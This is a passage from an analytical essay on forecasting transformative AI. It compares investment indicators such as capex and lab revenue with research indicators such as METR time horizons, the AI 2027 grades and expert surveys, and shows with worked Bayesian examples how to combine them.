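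Adding the growth of research staff to the model changes the result only slightly, from a 50% slowdown in time-horizon growth to about 45% when compute growth halves. But the estimate uses human staff numbers, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute suggests that the model overstates the delay, at least for a short slowdown. The model's dates are also too late if time horizons keep doubling in less than the seven months it assumes from earlier data. A crash in 2027 might therefore barely delay an Automated Coder that was already close, but it could delay later milestones by years if investment did not recover.

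## Comparing the records of investment-based and research-based forecasts

Both kinds of forecaster have mostly underestimated AI since 2022. Financial analysts expected too little spending, survey respondents expected too little revenue, and experts gave low odds to mathematical results that AI soon achieved. These errors don't show which method gives the right date for transformative AI, because it has not arrived.

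### A fair test

A forecast needs a date and an outcome that an outsider could check before anyone can score it. "Anthropic's run rate will pass OpenAI's by June 2026" meets this test, unlike "AI spending will keep growing fast." An investment-based forecast also needs two scores, one for the indicator and one for the AI date inferred from it. Suppose someone predicted in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined run rate of $149 billion in October 2026, and that transformative AI would therefore arrive in 2031. The revenue prediction was perfect, but that is very little evidence for the date. The same applies when a researcher predicts a test score and infers a date from it.

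So far, forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive can be proved wrong only by being too early. Hans Moravec's compute-based prediction of human-level AI by 2010 was clearly wrong, but no one can show that a prediction of 2060 is too late until human-level AI arrives. Any record compiled today is therefore biased in favor of forecasters who predicted later dates.

Forecasters should also have to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters as people who ranked in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's forecasting competition or did very well on a similar public site. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Individual participants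 and the group's median forecast both failed to beat the rule, which had an advantage because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Participants' short-term accuracy also had no clear relation to their views on risks by 2100, so a good record on next year's indicators may be weak evidence of a forecaster's long-term judgement.

### Forecasts of spending and revenue

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that extended trends in compute and algorithms to predict AGI. He projected about $500 billion of AI investment in 2026, half of Goldman Sachs's current estimate of $1 trillion. His revenue forecasts were too high. OpenAI's revenue had been doubling every six months, and he expected this trend to bring its run rate to about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025. The actual figure at the end of 2024 was about $5.5 billion. He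 also calculated that, on the same trend, a large technology company would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. Anthropic had reached only $65 billion at the end of July, although it and OpenAI together passed $100 billion by August. His main conclusion, that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", can't be judged yet.

Financial analysts' forecasts were also too low, even though they covered only the next year. According to Goldman Sachs, the consensus forecast at the start of both 2024 and 2025 was for hyperscalers' capex to grow by about 20%, but it grew by more than 50% both times. In December 2025 analysts expected capex of $527 billion for 2026, and their more recent forecast is $794 billion.

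The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a 75% chance that Big Tech capital spending would exceed $500 billion in 2026, according to *AI Forecasting*. He also expected revenue of $30 billion for OpenAI and $15 billion for Anthropic. Four companies alone now expect to spend at least $720 billion. Anthropic's revenue passed $15 billion by the end of June, according to Blodget's quarterly figures.

One of the simplest and most successful commercial forecasts came from Epoch AI in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year since reaching $1 billion, while OpenAI's had grown 3.4-fold, so Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI by mid-2026 if both trends continued. Epoch AI called this an aggressive way to forecast, because fast growth often slows and Anthropic's had already slowed to sevenfold a year. A reader replied that Anthropic would be lucky to catch up by the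 end of the year.

Anthropic announced a run rate above $47 billion in May, while OpenAI's later results imply about $29 billion at the end of June. The difference is too large for accounting methods to explain. Anthropic outgrew even the aggressive trend. Growing tenfold a year from $9 billion at the end of 2025 would have brought it to about $35 billion by the end of July, but it reached $65 billion. However, the forecast was about two competitors, so Anthropic could have overtaken OpenAI by winning its customers, without any improvement in AI.

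### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted both commercial and research indicators in a single scenario with specific dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measured how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. An indicator that takes six months to change as much as the scenario predicted for three months has a pace of 50%.

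The commercial predictions were fairly accurate, apart from the one for OpenAI's valuation. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and compute growth was mostly on schedule. The scenario predicted a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI did not reach it until October.

The scenario's predictions about capabilities had a more mixed record. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. METR's time horizons were growing at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace. The lower figure is based on a graph that was published with the scenario and contained an error.

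Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress on the scenario's measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75%. Someone who had checked only revenue and compute would have thought the whole scenario was on schedule. The grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58–66%, while treating each separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters were also grading their own work, although they published their data.

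### Forecasts of research progress

The dates that AI researchers give in surveys have shifted a great deal. In 2022, the median respondent to a large survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, the median date was 2047. Nobody can yet say which date is closer, but some of the shorter-term forecasts have already proved too late. The 2022 respondents expected AI to write simple Python programs around 2027, but language models could do this by 2024 at the latest.

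Participants in the 2022 tournament made similar mistakes. In July 2025, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this question and three language-model benchmarks, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

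In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040, of solving or substantially helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. By 2026 Carollo and colleagues were citing the apparent resolution of one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as a sign that AI was speeding up research. One result can't show that the panel was badly calibrated, because events with a 10% chance do happen, but it too suggests that experts underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

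Panellists who gave low figures often argued that AI lacked an essential capability and that these problems required "deep conceptual breakthroughs" or entirely new AI architectures. Others relied on the historical rate at which mathematicians had solved the problems, which was only one of the seven in 25 years.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, made a similar argument about coding agents in October 2025. According to FutureSearch (2025), when he was asked what the bottlenecks were, he replied, "Actually making it work." *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Anthropic's agent Claude Code had a revenue run rate above $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Customers probably would not have paid that much for an agent that did not work. Karpathy may have been right about what agents lacked in October, but a forecaster who identifies a missing capability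 still doesn't know how long researchers will take to supply it.

METR's time-horizon trend has a better record. In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and roughly every four months since 2024. The best model it had tested, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes. Doubling every seven months would have given 2.4 hours, and doubling every four months about 4.8.

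LEAP's experts were more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 they expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030. If horizons double every four months, they would rise from three hours to eight in less than six months.

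Even with an accurate time-horizon forecast, the predicted date for advanced AI depends on the horizon it is assumed to need. Kokotajlo had assumed an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

### People who forecast both

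The fairest comparison comes from people who predicted both kinds of indicator at the same time. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Indicator | When forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Forecast gain as share of actual gain |
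|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 66% |

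The last column uses a logarithmic scale for revenue, because revenue grows by multiplication.

Epoch AI concludes that respondents were mostly right about benchmarks but substantially underestimated revenue. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, while revenue grew about 4.8-fold from that level. On that basis, respondents predicted 79% of the growth, so their revenue forecast was better than their forecasts for OSWorld and Cybench.

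AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that survey respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. The scores therefore couldn't show whose long-term views were right.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological-anchors report, graded her own survey answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been too optimistic about most benchmarks but had predicted only $17 billion of revenue. For December 2026, she predicted a run rate of $110 billion for the same three labs. OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed that by the end of October, whichever accounting method is used. She also expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise by 15 points during the year, and it had risen by about seven by mid-August.

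LEAP's experts seem to have underestimated progress in both research and construction. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although this meant solving only five of 15 problems.

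The same experts expected the world's hyperscale data centres to have 92 GW of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 GW in 2024. Bernstein expects manufacturers to ship enough AI equipment in 2026 alone to fill 35.5 GW of data-centre capacity. If most of that equipment goes into hyperscale sites and shipments do not fall, hyperscale capacity will pass 92 GW years earlier than the experts expected.

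### Autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, commercial figures suggested slower AI progress than research estimates did. Anthropic's revenue run rate grew by only about 9% between the end of July and the end of September, and Nolan reports that the company returned to an operating loss in the third quarter. The AI Futures Project's rule is that revenue grows tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that rule, 9% growth corresponds to a rise of about 0.6 points in two months, compared with 2.5 at the usual pace. Yet METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

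Both findings could be true, because only released models earn revenue. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks that reading is untenable once Anthropic's internal models, which customers couldn't buy, are included.

Two months is also too short to judge a revenue trend. Anthropic's run rate rose ninefold in the ten months to the end of October, which is about 17 index points a year under the same rule. Over this longer period the apparent slowdown disappears, but the pace is only slightly above the usual 15 points a year and far short of a doubling.

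The AI Futures Project reacted strongly to METR's estimate. Its forecasters had already moved their median dates for the Automated Coder several times:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November both expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced system, in 2027. Lifland's date for this milestone was at least two years earlier than the date he had given in August for the easier one. In August the project judged progress to be 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

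The agreement between the project's three methods in August had done little to rule out this kind of surprise. The project used revenue, time horizons and coding uplift to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, but it used the same model each time to predict how quickly effective compute would grow. If that model underestimated the speed of research, all three dates would be too late.

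METR's report changed the estimate of that speed. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The AI Futures Project had made the opposite correction a year earlier. In its December 2025 model, it put full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

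The coding-uplift method shows how much difference the new estimate makes. The simple version in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

*months remaining = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))*

In August Kokotajlo estimated that AI made a lab's programmers twice as fast, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would require 20-fold uplift. That gives 5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 21 months, or May 2028. (The full model gave an earlier date.)

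Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that METR's estimate implies far more uplift than that. If total progress doubles while compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, improving algorithms two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up.

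If uplift is tenfold in November, the same formula gives 5 × log₂(19 / 9) = 5.4 months, or April 2027. This is only an illustration, because Cotra's figure covers all research work and assumes that AI caused the whole doubling. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12-fold uplift, which seems to support her figure. But in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had called the company's staff survey weak evidence, citing its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty in judging their own speedup.

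Lifland and colleagues tried several other methods in November, and most gave dates in 2027. The earliest date, February 2027, came from keeping only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate. The latest, mid-2028, came from extrapolating from staff reports of uplift. Nearly all the methods depended on METR's report or on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

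Research-based forecasters also failed to predict the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. Measurements from inside a lab were more informative than sales that autumn, but the experts had predicted those measurements incorrectly.

### How much do the redactions matter?

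Because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Cotra, METR also could not publish its reasons for attributing about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

The AI Futures Project's 1.7-fold estimate depends on that 80%, because 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8 = 1.7. METR's published figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and the same calculation then gives 1.4^0.8 = 1.3, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected. The public data alone could therefore support a much smaller surprise, and a forecaster who makes the full move to 2027 relies heavily on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

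In one case, private evidence supported METR by pointing to faster progress than the public statement did. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

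A forecaster can use the public range to test how much the redactions matter. A milestone 24 months away at the old pace would be 12 months away if the pace had doubled, 17 months at 1.4 times the old pace, and 22 months at 1.1 times, the lowest result from METR's alternative analyses. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moves strongly towards shorter timelines if METR's findings are taken at face value. Someone who gives no weight to the redacted evidence still has a reason to expect AI sooner, but perhaps by only a few months.

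## Combining the evidence into one forecast

The evidence on transformative AI comes in different forms. Revenue trends give a date, METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a rate of progress, and company budgets give a sum of money. A forecaster can combine them by converting each into a probability that transformative AI arrives by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030.

### From trends to dated probabilities

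Suppose a forecaster uses Erdil's $20 trillion threshold and starts from the two leading labs' $149 billion run rate of October 2026. The forecaster gives a 20% chance that revenue grows 4.1-fold a year and reaches the threshold in spring 2030, a 25% chance that it triples each year and gets there in spring 2031, and a 25% chance that it doubles each year and gets there in late 2033. The remaining 30% is the chance that growth stalls before the threshold. The total chance of reaching the threshold is then 20% by the end of 2030, 45% by the end of 2031 and 70% by the end of 2033.

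A forecast of an earlier milestone must be multiplied by the chance that the milestone leads to transformation in the time remaining. If an Automated Coder has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and such a system has a 40% chance of transforming the economy within three years, together they give a 20% chance of transformation by the end of 2030. Automated Coders that arrive after 2027 would add a little to that.

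The forecaster also has to check what each forecast assumes. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. For example, a forecast made on that assumption might give a 60% chance of transformative AI by some date. If there is a 25% chance of a deliberate slowdown, and a slowdown would cut the 60% to 20%, the overall chance is 50% (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%).

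Finally, the model itself may be wrong. The project's model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

### Why three rising indicators may be one piece of evidence

A better model scores higher on tests, then attracts customers, and the extra revenue encourages companies to build more data centres. A forecaster who treats test scores, revenue and construction as independent evidence of progress counts the same improvement three times.

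Neyman (2024) uses medical tests to explain the error in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. If 0.1% of people have a disease and a positive result is ten times as likely for those who have it, one positive test raises a patient's chance of having it to about 1%. A second, independent positive test would raise it to about 9%. But if the second test always makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at about 1%.

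Capex can also rise by itself, because managers can order chips based on a forecast. If capex rises faster than before while revenue and capabilities stay on trend, the cause is more likely to be optimism than a technical advance. If only capabilities rise, a lab may be keeping its best models for its own research.

Forecasters also influence one another. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) points out that experts often exchange views before they report, so the value of combining their forecasts depends on how they are connected as well as how many there are. Kokotajlo, for example, chose a longer doubling time for coding uplift partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Averaging his forecast with Lifland's therefore counts some of Lifland's opinion twice.

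A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* methods have the same typical error σ, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, then:

*typical error of the average = σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)*

If three independent methods are each typically wrong by three years, their average is typically wrong by 1.7 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is still typically wrong by 2.8 years, so the second and third methods add almost nothing. Both figures assume that the methods have no shared bias, which averaging cannot remove.

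### Averages, weights and scenarios

Averaging forecasters' probabilities for a fixed date gives a combined estimate of how likely a milestone is by then. Among the AI Futures Project's forecasters, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030, Halstead 60% and Kokotajlo nearly 90%, an average of about two-thirds. All three have since become more confident of an early arrival. In August 2026 their median dates averaged December 2028, but that average doesn't give the probability that the Automated Coder will arrive by then. Averaging probabilities also works when a forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive and so has no average date to give.

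*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that simple averages of forecasts are hard to beat. In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger showed how to choose the weights that minimise the combined error, using the size of each method's errors and the correlations between them. But forecasters have to estimate those weights from past errors, and mistakes in the estimates can cancel out the benefit. Nobody has past errors for forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, so precise weights would be especially hard to justify.

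A sensible compromise is to average related methods first. Suppose forecasts based on capex, chip sales and revenue give chances of 30%, 30% and 36%, while one based on research speed gives 60%. A simple average of all four is 39%, but it gives three-quarters of the weight to closely related commercial data. Averaging the three commercial forecasts first gives 32%, and averaging that with the research forecast gives 46%.

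An average of forecasts can also be too close to the starting point. Suppose two forecasters both start at 20%, and each sees evidence that doubles the odds. Their average is then 33%, which is right if they saw the same evidence. If their evidence was independent, the odds should double twice, which gives 50%. Statisticians use the term "extremizing" for moving an average further from its starting point in this way.

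*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) shows that the forecasts alone do not reveal how much to extremize. If each new piece of evidence adds less than the one before, averaging two forecasts achieves at least 71% of the improvement in accuracy that someone who knew all the evidence could achieve. Extremizing by the right fixed amount raises this guarantee to 76%, while choosing a forecaster at random achieves only 50%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) advises extremizing little when forecasters work closely together and much more when forecasts come from widely different sources. Many AI forecasters rely on the same data from METR and Anthropic, so their average probably needs little extremizing.

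When forecasts can be checked regularly, the last error can be used to correct the next forecast. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) finds that the errors of combined economic forecasts tend to persist, and that adding about half of the last error to the next forecast often improves it. Analysts' forecast for the growth of hyperscalers' capex in 2024 was about 30 percentage points too low. Adding half of that error to their 20% forecast for 2025 would have given about 35%, which was still too low but much closer. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that most groups had erred in the same direction for 18 months, so this correction may suit AI forecasts. It can't be applied to the date of transformative AI, because there is no last error to add.

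Scenarios, by contrast, show how events could affect one another. CFG, a European think tank, began its AI scenarios by listing 25 factors that could shape the technology's future. But adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true, as Lifland acknowledges in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). A scenario with five independent details, each 80% likely, has only a 33% chance of being entirely right. Scenarios used to calculate probabilities should therefore be few and broad, and together they should cover every possibility without overlapping.

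### A worked forecast

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A forecaster considers three paths for AI spending up to 2030 and estimates the chance of transformative AI on each:

| Spending | Probability | Chance of transformative AI by end of 2030 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 50% | 50% | 25.0% |
| Slows | 35% | 30% | 10.5% |
| Falls | 15% | 15% | 2.3% |
| Total | 100% | – | 38% |

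The middle path could occur even if investors remain confident. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and putting it to use. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be delayed from around 2030 to about 2035.

Now suppose capex falls for two quarters in a row. The forecaster thinks this had a 5% chance of happening if spending is on the growing path, 30% if it is slowing and 90% if it is falling. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each path:

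*new probability = old probability × likelihood / sum of these products for all paths*

| Spending | Old probability | Likelihood of the fall | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| Slows | 35% | 30% | 10.5% | 39.6% |
| Falls | 15% | 90% | 13.5% | 50.9% |
| Total | 100% | – | 26.5% | 100% |

Each new probability is the product divided by 26.5%. The forecaster then multiplies the new probabilities by the same chances of transformative AI as before:

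*0.094 × 50% + 0.396 × 30% + 0.509 × 15% = 24%*

The two bad quarters lower the forecast from 38% to 24%. If the same period had passed without them, the forecast would have risen only to 43%, because the forecaster already thought two bad quarters unlikely.

Counting the same news twice would significantly distort the forecast. Suppose Nvidia then reports lower sales and the forecaster applies the same likelihoods again, lowering the forecast to 18%. But Nvidia's sales are largely the hyperscalers' chip purchases, which the capex figures already include, so the forecast should stay close to 24%.

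The calculation also assumes that the fall in capex changes the probabilities of the three paths but not the chance of transformative AI on each path. But the cause of the fall matters, as it does for a surplus of chips. A gain in efficiency should raise that chance on each path, and weak demand should lower it.

The AI Futures Project got its February 2027 date for a Superhuman AI Researcher from a similar update, by keeping only the simulation runs that matched METR's estimate. When Lifland and colleagues also required runs to show a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the date moved later, because that speedup implied slower growth than in most of the remaining runs. Few runs matched METR's estimate, so the filtered forecast relies on unusual runs of a model whose output had just been far off.

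### When investment news matters

Return to the original probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15%, and suppose AI speeds up research enough to raise the chance of transformative AI on every path:

| Spending | Original chance | Chance with faster research |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 50% | 70% |
| Slows | 30% | 60% |
| Falls | 15% | 50% |
| Overall forecast | 38% | 64% |
| Overall forecast after capex falls for two quarters | 24% | 56% |

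The same fall in capex now lowers the forecast by about 8 percentage points instead of 14. The news changes the probabilities of the spending paths by the same amount, but the chance of transformative AI now differs less between them. In the original example, that chance is 35 points higher if spending grows than if it falls. With faster research, the difference is 20 points.

Investment news is therefore informative when it helps distinguish the paths and those paths lead to very different chances of transformative AI. Continued high capex often doesn't help distinguish them, because existing commitments can keep spending high after investors lose confidence, as happened in the railway boom.

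How informative investment news is depends on how heavily AI research depends on compute. In the basic model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compute alone drives algorithmic progress, so investment news is highly informative. It is less informative in the version that adds research labour. A fall in spending matters less when labour has more weight and when AI can supply more of that labour without extra chips.

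Compute would probably still matter a good deal. In a note on productivity at Anthropic, METR (2026) guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research. This is why the example with faster research still gives a lower chance if spending falls.

A forecaster who is unsure whether research has sped up can average the two cases. Giving each a 50% chance produces a forecast of 51%. In practice, faster research would also make continued growth in spending more likely, since better models attract customers and investors.

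### What to track

| Observation | What it would change | How often it appears | Usual false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' capex and forecasts | Probabilities of the spending paths | Quarterly | Late deliveries or higher component prices |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | Whether labs can keep paying for compute | Roughly quarterly | A quiet season or a change of accounting method |
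| Rental prices of older chips | Probability of overbuilding, followed by a fall in spending | Weekly | The normal yearly fall in the price of compute |
| Time horizons and capability scores | Chance of transformative AI on every path | With each major model | One unusually large training run |
| Outside studies of AI's effect on research | The same chances, and how much they differ between paths | A few times a year | A lab catching up with its rivals |
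| Output per worker at companies that have reorganised around AI | Expected delay between capable AI and economic change | Yearly | Early adoption costs that look like failure |

Capability scores need particular care. When Claude Mythos appeared to be ahead of the trend, Todd noted that the result might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have brought later progress forward by increasing training compute by an unusual amount. Mythos's other scores suggested a time horizon of about 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's tests took 30 hours. Models may also have seen some of the answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions.

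Measures of research speed can mislead in a similar way. METR suggests that a rise in code output per researcher could overstate progress, because AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function. Some of the extra code may also be low-value work that nobody would have written without AI.

Forecasters should write down the likelihoods before the figures arrive. Otherwise, a forecaster who sees capex fall may decide that such falls are common even when spending is growing, and raise the likelihood of a fall in that case from 5% to 20%. The forecast would then stay at 30% instead of falling to 24%. Doing this every quarter could let the forecaster ignore bad news indefinitely.
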